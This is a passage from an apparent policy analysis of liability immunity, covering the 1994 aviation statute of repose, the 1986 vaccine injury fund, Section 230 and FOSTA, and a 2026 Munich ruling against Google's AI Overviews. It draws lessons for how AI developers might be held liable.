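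The timing suggests that liability did not cause most of the initial collapse. *GARA*, an aviation lawyer's review in AVweb, puts 1983 production at 2,600 aircraft, so about nine-tenths of the fall between 1978 and 1994 had happened by then. According to Works in Progress, liability insurance was still getting cheaper in the early 1980s, and its price jumped only several years after aircraft sales began to fall. Sales of boats and recreational vehicles also collapsed around 1980, as they would if fuel prices and recession caused the decline.

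Liability is a better explanation for the industry's failure to recover. Boat sales had rebounded by 1985, but Cessna stopped making piston aircraft the next year, when insurance costs were rising sharply. It kept making business jets, which earned higher margins and were flown by professional pilots with good safety records. Like the polymer suppliers, Cessna gave up the product that combined high legal risk with low profit. Its chief executive called lawsuits the "sole reason" for the decision. John Baker, a former president of the main pilots' association, instead blamed bad business decisions by the manufacturers.

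The slump may have made flying more dangerous, because owners kept their old planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the 90 percent fall in sales to liability, but if recession and fuel prices caused much of that fall, liability was responsible for only part of the extra accidents. They also found that high prices led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have higher accident and fatality rates.

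Fear of lawsuits also delayed some new technology. Rodriguez reports that Unison Industries, a parts maker, shelved an electronic ignition system before 1985 because a better product might have helped plaintiffs sue over the older systems it had already sold. The company began selling the new system after Congress changed the law.

### The 18-year limit

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* is a statute of repose, a rule that ends a manufacturer's liability after a fixed period. The period is 18 years from when the manufacturer delivers the plane to its first buyer or to a dealer. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. A new part starts its own 18-year period, but only for accidents that the part causes. The Act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and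 it leaves written warranties in force. Patients being flown for emergency care and people outside the plane can still sue, however old the plane is.

Rodriguez reports that 92 percent of pilots supported the Act, although they were giving up their own right to sue. They wanted manufacturers to keep making affordable planes. Congress made exceptions for patients and bystanders because they had not agreed to the bargain, but it made none for ordinary passengers. Congress also reasoned that most defects would be found during 18 years of federally required inspections. Critics pointed to Beech's V-tail Bonanza, whose tail sometimes broke in flight. Beech took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect. Rodriguez thinks Beech would probably have lost the Act's protection because of its conduct.

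One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Cessna decided to build a new factory within four months of the Act and had shipped 3,000 piston planes by 2001. GAO's experts rated the Act the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing, followed by economic growth and fractional ownership, in which several customers buy shares in one aircraft. Fractional ownership mostly involves business jets, so it cannot explain why shipments of piston planes nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 2000, though economic growth might explain some of that increase.

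The recovery was also limited. Shipments in 2000 were less than a sixth of their 1978 level. The average price of a new piston plane rose 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, had warned that if the industry revived, people would give the Act too much credit and overlook other causes.

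The Act may have done only a little to make new planes more profitable. If a plane brings the same expected legal cost every year for 40 years, ending liability after 18 years removes 55 percent of the total. But at an interest rate of 7 percent, it removes only about a quarter of the cost as valued on the day of sale, because the later payments are so far away. The immediate benefit to an established company like Cessna was relief from future claims over the thousands of planes it had sold before 1976.

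### How owners and pilots responded

The Act removed a form of insurance for aircraft owners. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this change to measure moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss.

A simplified version of their model resembles Shavell's, except that both sides can help to prevent accidents. The owner spends e on precautions, the manufacturer spends q on safe design, and the manufacturer pays a share s of the harm h. With p again the probability of an accident, the owner minimizes

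e + p(e, q)(1 − s)h

and the manufacturer minimizes

q + p(e, q)sh

Reducing the manufacturer's liability gives the owner more reason to be careful and the manufacturer less, so accidents could rise or fall. When a plane turns 18, the manufacturer's liability drops to zero, but the manufacturer decided how safe to make the plane many years earlier. Any change in the accident rate at that point should therefore come from the behaviour of owners and pilots.

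In their 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok matched a sample of 20,000 planes from the federal registry to accident records from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, adjusting for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effects of age. A plane's chance of an accident in a given year was about 0.74 percent, and losing the right to sue reduced it by 11.2 percent. In a separate comparison, they followed planes as they turned 18 after 1994 and found a fall of 11.6 percent. The figure in the published article is 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's post.

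As a check, repeating the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987 showed no fall. Another comparison used only planes aged 17 and 19, which are nearly alike except for the owner's right to sue. It gave an estimated fall of 16 percent but was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The working paper also examined how people changed their flying:

| Behaviour | Estimated change when owners lost the right to sue |
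|---|---|
| Share of planes in active use | Down 5 percent |
| Share of flying hours at night | Down 67 percent, from an average of 13 percent of hours |
| Crew wearing seat belts | Up 5 percentage points |
| Pilot filed a flight plan | Up 13 percentage points |
| Plane inspected in the past year | Up 14 percentage points |

Average hours flown also seem to have fallen, but the evidence is weak. The last three rows come from accidents that the FAA blamed on weather alone. Because a lack of precautions did not cause these accidents, the planes involved should resemble the rest of the fleet.

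Some of these estimates are less reliable than the main result. The night-flying data cover only two years after the Act, and the figures for individual precautions do not adjust for changes that affected planes of every age, such as a general rise in the use of flight plans. When Helland and Tabarrok combined all the precautions into one measure and made that adjustment, they found an increase of about 10 percent.

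The fall in accidents is measured per plane, not per hour flown, so it includes the effect of flying less. Some pilots may have switched to younger planes, which would have raised accidents in the comparison group and exaggerated the result. The working paper found a fall only in minor accidents, and owners with nobody to sue may have reported fewer of those. The published article, as Tabarrok summarizes it, found a fall in both minor and major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. Pilots have the most control over such accidents, so this finding supports the explanation that they became more careful.

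The study cannot show whether the Act made new designs safer or more dangerous. A plane that turned 18 in 1994 was built in 1976, so the Act could not have changed how it was made. Designers of new planes still face 18 years of liability, and nobody has isolated the effect of removing liability after that. Rodriguez notes that general aviation accidents fell from 10.67 per 100,000 flying hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002. This decline is reassuring, but it began before the Act, and most accidents involve pilot error.

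Manufacturers can also make old planes safer by issuing warnings, supplying parts and improving training. According to Flying magazine, liability led several manufacturers to require special training for particular models, which reduced accidents. Ending liability weakens the incentive to take these steps, though the FAA can still order repairs.

### Lawsuits against mechanics and parts makers

After the Act, injured people and their lawyers looked for other defendants. AVweb lists pilots, aircraft owners, mechanics, dealers and the makers of replacement parts. Rodriguez reports that insurance premiums for some maintenance and flight-training businesses tripled. This shift away from aircraft manufacturers may have been partly justified, since official data linked only about 1 percent of accidents to design or manufacturing defects.

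Some of the new defendants then withdrew. AviationPros' *Unintended Consequences* (2007) reports that larger repair shops had begun to turn away older planes, leaving the work to small shops, some of them uninsured. AviationPros' *Need a Carburetor?* (2008) reports that Precision Airmotive stopped making carburetors because its liability premiums exceeded its income from selling them. Both are trade magazine accounts, and nobody seems to have counted the lawsuits or measured the effect on maintenance. They suggest that some owners who wanted to take better care of an old plane had more trouble finding someone to work on it.

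The rule on new parts also caused difficulties for manufacturers revising their manuals. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that a helicopter's flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising it can restart the 18-year period for accidents related to the revision. The helicopter had run out of usable fuel, and the plaintiffs said the manual should have warned that the engine could not burn the last two gallons. AVweb points out that a manufacturer that adds a warning may expose itself to new lawsuits, while one that leaves it out may lose its protection because it concealed a danger.

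### AI models that stay in use

Like aircraft, AI models can stay in use long after release. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or retire it, so the model's quality (q in Helland and Tabarrok's terms) is not fixed. Ending the developer's liability after a set period might make users more careful, but it would give the developer less reason to maintain the model, so accidents could increase. The comparison with aircraft is closer for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall.

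The argument that defects will appear with time is also weaker for AI. An old plane does much the same job as when it was new, under regular inspection. Someone may connect an old AI model to new tools or discover a way around its safeguards, so years of safe use are weaker evidence of future safety. A legislature that set a time limit on lawsuits would have to decide whether an update restarts it. If an update restarted the limit for every harm, developers would be discouraged from fixing old models. A rule like the one Congress wrote for aircraft parts, which restarts the limit only for harm that the new part causes, would discourage them less.

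Whether AI users would respond as pilots did depends on what they know and control. Pilots have training and a licence, and they risk their own lives. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and its consumers get a lot of safety information, so people may not respond the same way elsewhere. A software company using an AI agent is in a fairly similar position to a pilot. It can limit the agent's access, keep backups and review the agent's work before using it. It would probably take more of these precautions if it could not recover its losses from the developer. Someone asking a chatbot about a subject they do not understand has few ways to check the answer, and making that person bear the loss would do little for safety beyond discouraging use.

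Bystanders have even less control. A company can secure its network against intrusions by other people's AI agents, but it cannot choose which models those people use or how closely they supervise them. A person can do almost nothing to prevent a stranger from cloning their voice for a scam. The 1994 Act let people on the ground keep their right to sue. The case for doing the same with AI is at least as strong, because bystanders receive neither the product nor a lower price in return for giving up that right.

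## Childhood vaccines: immunity combined with a compensation fund

In the early 1980s, American parents began suing the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, over brain damage in their children. A dose had cost 76 cents in 1975, but by 1986 the leading maker charged $11.40 and most manufacturers had left the market. Congress then barred most lawsuits over childhood vaccines and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to pay people injured by the vaccines. Prices fell, and there is no good evidence that vaccines became less safe, although the studies of safety are weak. Because the FDA must approve every vaccine before sale, the episode also tests whether regulation can replace liability.

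### The lawsuits over whooping cough vaccine

Vaccine makers once had fairly strong legal protection. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that courts regarded vaccines as "unavoidably unsafe" products. A company that made a vaccine properly and warned doctors of the side effects was generally not liable for them. Two rulings by a federal appeals court weakened this protection. In 1974 the court held Wyeth liable to a Texas girl who developed polio after a public clinic vaccinated her. Wyeth had disclosed the risk in the package insert, but the court said the company also had to make sure her parents received a warning. In 1977 the court applied the same reasoning to a vaccine given by a family's own paediatrician.

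The 1974 ruling was already affecting supply in 1976, when the government planned to vaccinate nearly everyone against swine flu. Manufacturers could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to carry the risk themselves. Congress made the federal government the defendant in place of the manufacturers. About 45 million people received the vaccine, and some developed a paralysing nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome. By the end of 1983, the government had paid claimants more than $73 million, or less than $2 per person vaccinated.

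The DTP lawsuits followed a 1982 television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, and local and national news programmes showed excerpts from it. Parents then formed a campaign group, according to Orenstein (2026) in *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP)*. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* that lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, while the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. In 1986 there were 255 new suits.

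The vaccine caused fevers and sometimes convulsions, but later research did not support the claim that it caused permanent brain damage. In 2006, researchers led by the Australian neurologist Samuel Berkovic examined 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine. Eleven had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy, so they would probably have become ill anyway. Manufacturers therefore faced liability mostly for harm the vaccine had not caused. More careful manufacturing could not have prevented that harm, so the legal cost worked like a tax on selling the vaccine.

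### Why the price rose and manufacturers left

Comparing the price of DTP with that of DT, which protects against only diphtheria and tetanus, gives an estimate of that tax, because adding the pertussis component costs almost nothing. The economist Richard Manning made this comparison, and *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) builds on his work. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost two cents more than a dose of DT, and the gap hardly changed until 1982. It then widened as lawsuits over the pertussis component multiplied. By 1986 it made up nearly 96 percent of the price of DTP, and Manning attributed the whole gap to liability.

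Whether liability drove manufacturers out is less certain. By 1986 the United States had two makers of DTP and one each of the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR). But Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, argue that vaccine markets tend towards one or two suppliers even without lawsuits. A company must spend heavily on research, trials and a factory before it sells anything, while each extra dose costs little to make. Competition can therefore push the price too low to repay the initial investment, and all but one company may eventually leave.

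Danzon and Pereira tested this with records of when companies gave up American vaccine licences between 1901 and 2003. A company was more likely to give up a licence if it had more competitors or a new one had just entered, and less likely if it was the only supplier. Liability alone would not produce this pattern. Companies also gave up licences more often after the mid-1960s, when courts were adopting strict product liability. But the FDA was raising its standards and the government was buying more vaccines in the same years, and Danzon and Pereira could not separate the three effects.

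What happened after the 1986 Act supports their argument. If liability had been the main reason manufacturers left, immunity should have brought them back. But only 12 licensed makers remained in 2002, down from 26 in 1967, and five of the eight recommended childhood vaccines had a single supplier. Liability was still dangerous in such a market because losing one more company could have ended the supply of a vaccine.

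### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act took full effect in October 1988. Someone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must first file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims. They generally cannot sue the manufacturer or the person who gave the vaccine for more than $1,000 until the court has ruled on the petition (Congressional Research Service, *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*, 2026).

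Officials called special masters decide the petitions. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes a table that lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, and the period in which the first symptom of each must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. In neither case does the petitioner have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, but it pays no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death, a limit that Congress has never raised. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails.

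The money comes from the tax on each dose. Congress at first based the tax on each vaccine's expected liability, so it was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents.

A petitioner who rejects the result can still sue, but on fewer grounds. A manufacturer that has properly warned doctors is not liable merely for failing to warn the patient directly, which reverses the rulings of the 1970s. Patients can still sue over a badly made batch. For years it was unclear whether they could also argue that the manufacturer should have sold a safer design, until the Supreme Court decided *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* in 2011. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a DTP dose in 1992, and her parents argued that a safer vaccine had been possible. The Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars all design claims over side effects. Justice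 Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their vaccines as science advanced.

### Prices after the Act

In November 1990 the president of Lederle, a leading DTP maker, told a federal commission that the company had cut its list price four times, from $11.40 in 1986 to $5.41. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, he attributed every cut to the decline in lawsuits and the new programme. DTP suppliers faced only 50 new suits in 1989. A second maker, Connaught, had cut its price by 59 percent.

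Buyers gained much less than these figures suggest, because they also paid the tax. Lederle's price fell by $5.99, but the tax added $4.56, so a dose cost only 13 percent less than in 1986. Buyers were still paying for injuries, but through the tax that financed the fund instead of the manufacturer's price. Merck's price for MMR rose over the same period from $15.15 to $24.11, and at most $4.44 of that rise was tax. Merck said it had never added a charge for liability.

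Philipson and colleagues tracked vaccine prices, excluding the tax, from 1988 to 1995. The price of DTP fell by 34 percent, and the prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines fell by 22 to 31 percent. Prices of DT and the oral polio vaccine, which had attracted few lawsuits, rose or stayed the same. This comparison supports the view that immunity lowered prices, but inflation accounts for much of the declines. The figures are in constant dollars, and consumer prices rose by about 29 percent over those years, so an unchanged list price would appear to fall by 22 percent.

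They also estimate that cheaper DTP raised the vaccine's total benefit to buyers and sellers by 11 percent in 1995. That is probably too high, because they assume that demand responds to price as it does for drugs that lose their patents, whereas every state requires these vaccines for school.

The saving in legal costs is easier to see. Manning estimated that before the Act, manufacturers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, shows about $5 billion in awards and $650 million in lawyers' fees and costs up to August 2026, or 13 cents per dollar awarded. This excludes the government's own costs. The ratio has worsened, reaching about 45 cents in the 2025 fiscal year, as typical awards have become smaller.

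### Whether vaccines became less safe

The Act could not have changed the design of vaccines already on sale, so Philipson and colleagues looked at new ones. They took reports of health problems after vaccination from a federal reporting system for 1990 to 2006 and divided them by the number of children of the recommended age. Five vaccines from before the Act averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children, compared with 9.3 for eight later ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

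*Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety* (DeLong, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared eight vaccines licensed before the Act with 21 licensed after it, and found that the later group had twice the rate of adverse events. These were early results in a conference abstract, and DeLong had not yet checked whether the diseases prevented by the later vaccines were more serious, which might justify more side effects.

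Neither comparison is good evidence about the effect of the Act. Anyone can report a problem without showing that the vaccine caused it. Doctors may also report more problems with a new vaccine because they are watching it closely. Above all, the vaccines prevent different diseases and work in different ways. In the data that Philipson and colleagues used, MMR had about seven times as many reports per child as DTP, though both vaccines predate the Act. Part of that gap is measurement error, because they counted children for all 17 years even though a newer vaccine replaced DTP in the 1990s.

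That newer vaccine, DTaP, contains purified parts of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells and causes fewer reactions. Manufacturers still introduced this safer design after they gained immunity. But Japan had used vaccines of this kind since 1981, so the design was not a result of immunity, and the lawsuits of the 1980s may have encouraged American companies to adopt it.

### Output and research

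Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare production of the four vaccines that the Act first protected with production of vaccines it did not cover, from 1980 to 1995. They found that the Act significantly increased the number of doses produced. They also found that Medicare's decision to pay for hepatitis B and flu vaccines for certain patients increased production three to six times as much as the Act did.

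Part of the Act's apparent effect may have another cause. Around 1990, health officials recommended a second dose of MMR, one of the four protected vaccines, and a federal official said this had doubled demand. Because the affected group contains so few vaccines, one such change could raise the estimated effect considerably.

Kim and colleagues measured research by counting clinical trials. Trials increased when Medicare paid for more vaccines. They did not increase overall when the Act reduced liability, though they did for vaccines with a single manufacturer, which could pass much of the tax on to buyers. Immunity therefore seems to have helped keep existing vaccines on sale but done little to produce new ones. A company invests in a new vaccine mainly if it expects enough people to buy it.

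### Whether a regulator can replace lawsuits

The case for immunity that Philipson and colleagues make depends on how strict the regulator is. Suppose that a company can make three versions of a vaccine, with these costs per dose:

| Version | Production cost | Expected legal cost | Total with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| Improved | $4 | $3 | $7 |
| Safest | $9 | $1 | $10 |

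With liability and no regulator, the company sells the improved version. If the regulator requires the safest version, the company sells that one with or without liability, and immunity only reduces its cost from $10 to $9. But if the regulator accepts the basic version, immunity leads the company to sell that instead of the improved one. Immunity therefore reduces safety unless the regulator already requires more safety than liability would produce.

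Philipson and colleagues think that the FDA usually does, because drug companies seldom run more trials than it requires. That is reasonable evidence about testing before approval, but weaker evidence about design, because a company can meet the FDA's standard of safety and effectiveness without looking for a better vaccine. They also accept that liability may be useful where the FDA enforces its rules poorly, and they would not extend immunity to fraud.

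Regulators miss some rare side effects. A trial with 3,000 volunteers has a 3 percent chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in 100,000, the estimated rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the swine flu vaccine. Regulators can also fail at routine checks. The National Research Council lists a case in which a court held the government liable for releasing polio vaccine that did not meet the government's own standards. It also lists four cases in which courts held makers of a combined vaccine liable because a new preservative had activated the pertussis component. After *Bruesewitz*, a claim over the choice of preservative would probably fail because it would count as a design claim.

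Courts miss things too, and they sometimes find harm where there is none. Government monitoring identified the swine flu reaction and stopped the programme before the litigation got far. In one later lawsuit, a woman won $324,000 on the testimony of a biochemist whose theory several other courts had rejected. She won partly because the government's lawyer failed to object in time. The DTP litigation was a much larger case of courts finding harm where there was none.

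In addition to relying on FDA approval, Congress used the Act to require a national system for reporting adverse events (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Lawsuits had paid victims, given companies a reason to be careful and brought problems to light. The fund replaced lawsuits fairly well as a way to pay victims, and monitoring replaced much of their role in revealing problems. The incentive to improve a vaccine that already meets the FDA's standard is the hardest to replace. A flat tax does not help, because a company pays the same amount however safe its vaccine is.

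### Changes in 2025 and 2026

This kind of immunity also depends on the government that administers it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines who became Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2025, promised that year to overhaul the programme. He wants to lengthen the three-year limit for filing claims, according to Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025), and has argued for covering more injuries, including autism. The programme examined thousands of autism claims in the 2000s and found no evidence that vaccines were responsible. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and spent $314 million that year, according to KFF, but claims for a condition as common as autism could exhaust it.

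In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the change in March, and the government appealed in April. The dispute matters for liability because the compensation programme covers vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the Secretary removed a vaccine from the programme's table of covered vaccines, people could sue its maker directly, and the maker might still owe the tax. It is unclear whether the Secretary has that power, and as of May 2026 he had not changed the table. In October his department announced a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

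Covid-19 vaccines come under a separate programme for emergencies, which gives manufacturers similar immunity but is much less favourable to claimants. Health department staff decide the claims without a hearing, and the programme does not pay for lawyers. By March 2026 it had found 95 of 6,827 decided Covid-19 vaccine claims eligible for compensation, whereas the main programme has compensated about half of the petitions it has decided.

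### What this means for AI

American developers do not need federal approval to release a general-purpose AI model, although several bills would create a regulator. Without a required minimum standard, immunity would have the same effect as in the example above, where the company switches from the improved version to the basic one. A law that granted immunity in return for publishing a safety plan would not solve this problem, because each developer would choose its own standard.

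Even if AI had a regulator, its approval would probably mean less than the FDA's approval of a vaccine. The FDA assesses a fixed formula for a stated use, while developers often update AI models and customers find new uses for them. A regulator would have to review important changes as well as the first release, and monitor the model in use. Until it did that well, liability would still be needed for the dangers it missed.

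A compensation fund would also be harder to run for AI than for vaccines. Someone who receives a vaccine has a record of the dose and the date, and the table lists only 14 injuries. AI can contribute to injuries as different as a wrong diagnosis, a stolen password and a suicide, often together with other causes. A fund might work for a narrow group of common, easily recognised losses. For very large losses, Congress could cap liability, as it has for nuclear accidents. A fund could charge each developer according to its safety record, which would preserve some of the incentive to make products safer that the flat vaccine tax removed.

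The public-benefit argument for immunity is also weaker for AI. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people too, so when a vaccine leaves the market, society loses far more than the manufacturer does. Some AI products, such as a system that detects disease outbreaks, may have comparable benefits, but many mainly benefit the people who pay for them, and immunity for the whole industry would cover those as well.

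## Online platforms: broad immunity and the 2018 exception for sex trafficking

In 1996 Congress gave websites broad immunity for what their users post, but created neither a fund for people harmed nor a regulator. When it protected vaccine makers from lawsuits, it created a fund for injured patients and kept the FDA's approval process. In 2018 Congress removed part of the 1996 immunity for sites that promote prostitution or contribute to sex trafficking. Some services closed within days, and many others moved abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence from them. Text that an AI system writes probably falls outside the 1996 immunity, because the company running the system supplies the words.

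### What Section 230 protects

The law has traditionally distinguished carriers from publishers, as the security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *AI and Liability* (2026). A phone company is not liable for what its callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints. Early online services fit neither description well. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe much like a bookshop, because the company did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts. A service could therefore reduce its liability by moderating less.

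Congress removed this penalty in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. According to *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), Congress wanted to promote free expression without making platforms police everything their users write, and to encourage platforms to filter voluntarily. Someone who posts a libel is still liable for it, but the victim may not be able to identify that person or collect any money.

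The immunity does not cover a service's own unlawful content. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, required users to disclose characteristics such as sex, on which housing law forbids discrimination. A federal appeals court ruled that the site had therefore helped create the discriminatory content and lost its protection. Section 230 also gives no immunity from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

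### Investment and moderation

Supporters often credit Section 230 with the growth of American internet companies. This is plausible, because a tiny legal risk per post adds up. If each of 100 million posts adds ten cents in expected legal costs, the total is $10 million, which could be more than a young company earns. But the effect is very hard to measure. Section 230 protected every American site from the same date, when the industry was small, so researchers have no unprotected American sites for comparison. European countries gave websites weaker protection and produced fewer large platforms, but they also had less venture capital and smaller national markets.

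Broad immunity could increase or reduce moderation, because a site no longer risks liability by moderating or by failing to moderate. Copyright law is a partial comparison, since in 1998 Congress gave websites a safe harbour from copyright claims if they remove infringing material after a complaint. Sites remove a great deal under this rule, including some lawful material, because they lose little by taking down one user's post. By contrast, a site can ignore a complaint about libel. Conditional immunity therefore seems to lead to more removals than broad immunity does.

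According to Baughman, courts have applied Section 230 to claims over terrorist recruitment material and false dating profiles. Most large sites still try to remove such content because users and advertisers dislike it. Immunity probably weakens moderation most where paying customers want the harmful content, as they did on sites that advertised commercial sex.

### The 2018 law and the first closures

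In 2010 Craigslist, a classified advertising site, was the leading American platform for commercial sex. It removed its "adult" section that year under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers moved to a competitor, Backpage. This shift, which GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) describes, happened without any change in the law.

Congress then passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, which took effect on April 11, 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run an online platform with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the conduct contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages. FOSTA also stopped Section 230 from blocking certain state prosecutions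 and certain lawsuits under an older trafficking statute.

Because FOSTA exposed operators to prison as well as damages, their response was probably stronger than civil liability alone would have produced. A company can insure against damages or raise its prices to cover them, but neither protects its managers from prison.

Craigslist closed its American personal ads within two days of the Senate's vote in March 2018, telling users that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people using the section were looking for dates, but separating them from people selling sex would have been expensive. The personal ads were free, and Craigslist earned its money from other listings, such as job ads. Like DuPont, it faced a risk to its whole business from a part that brought in almost no revenue. Reddit closed several forums about escorts in the same week.

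FOSTA's effect on wider content bans is less clear. Tumblr banned most adult content in December 2018. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after child abuse images appeared on the service. Critics often blame FOSTA for the ban, but the app's removal was a more immediate reason.

### Moves abroad

Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, five days before FOSTA took effect. GAO therefore warns that nobody can attribute later changes in the market to one event or the other. The closures at Craigslist and Reddit are better evidence of the law's effects because they came before the seizure.

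After the two events, the operators of many commercial sex platforms shut down or suspended their American operations, and others moved their platforms abroad, mainly to Europe. Justice Department officials told GAO that many operators moved their servers, web hosting and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal, but the officials did not know whether the operators or their staff had moved too. A platform could therefore move abroad with little change for the people who ran it or used it.

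No single platform replaced Backpage. Customers spread across smaller advertising sites, "hobby boards" where buyers review sex workers, and "sugar dating" sites that arrange paid relationships. Spam and scams increased on the advertising sites, perhaps because their operators could not attract or afford staff able to screen the ads. In November 2020 a GAO investigator using an American internet address reviewed 27 active platforms: 19 advertising sites, five hobby boards and three sugar dating sites.

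Investigators lost a source of evidence when Backpage was seized. The site had generally answered legal requests for information, and the police knew how it worked. Foreign platforms may not respond voluntarily, and a formal request through another government can take months or years. In a 2019 document, the FBI reported that it had become significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators after the seizure. Some activity also moved to social media and messaging apps, where encryption and disappearing messages hide it. The seizure caused at least part of these problems, so they can't all be attributed to FOSTA.

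### Effects on trafficking and on sex workers

The available figures do not show whether trafficking fell. In 2019, defendants mainly used the internet to find buyers in 84 percent of active federal sex trafficking cases where the method was known. After April 2018, prosecutors brought fewer new cases involving Backpage and more involving other platforms. But the total number of cases had been falling since 2015, largely because the Justice Department was bringing fewer of them. The number of prosecutions depends on the government's effort as well as the amount of crime, and it would also fall if victims became harder to find.

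Sex workers' groups argue that the closures made their work more dangerous, because online advertising let them screen clients and avoid working on the street. Surveys support this, with sex workers reporting lost income and more dangerous conditions. But the surveys mostly reach people in contact with campaigning groups and have no comparison group. They also cannot separate the effects of FOSTA from those of losing Backpage, a problem GAO also faced.

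Supporters of the exception can reply that services that profited from exploitation closed, and that fragmentation and scams make it harder for buyers to find what they want. That could reduce demand, although nobody has shown that it did. Supporters can also cite the new right to damages.

Victims had gained little from that right by March 2021. One person had sued under the new provision, seeking $26 million, but the court dismissed the case partly on the grounds of judicial immunity, so it was not a typical claim against a website. Prosecutors had brought one case for an aggravated offence, against the owner of CityXGuide. In an earlier case they had charged the basic offence, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count.

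Prosecutors said the law was new and that older racketeering and money laundering charges had worked well. They had used those charges against the owner of myRedBook in 2014 and Backpage's operators in 2018. This weakens the case for the new crime, since the government could already close the largest site without it. We can conclude less about the civil remedy, because GAO counted only claims under the new provision and left out those under the older trafficking statute, which FOSTA had partly exempted from Section 230. The law could also have had a large effect even if it was rarely used, because a service that closes to avoid liability gives nobody a reason to sue.

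### The Munich ruling on AI summaries

Google's search engine often shows an AI Overview, a summary that an AI model writes from web pages. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

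The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email in February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced similar text. On May 28, a regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims (LG München I, 2026).

German courts had previously required search engines to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. They reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to the overviews, because links already make the internet usable and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The overview also had its own wording and structure, and it associated the publisher with companies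 that none of the cited pages connected to the publisher. The court therefore treated the text as Google's own statement.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check it every time. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* emphasizes the court's point that the publishers could not sue the source websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had kept its old protection, victims of less obvious falsehoods would have had no effective remedy.

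The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation, and does not yet make Google pay for harm. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. The court also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains. A duty to check only after a complaint would cost much less, but it would do nothing about the first false statement.

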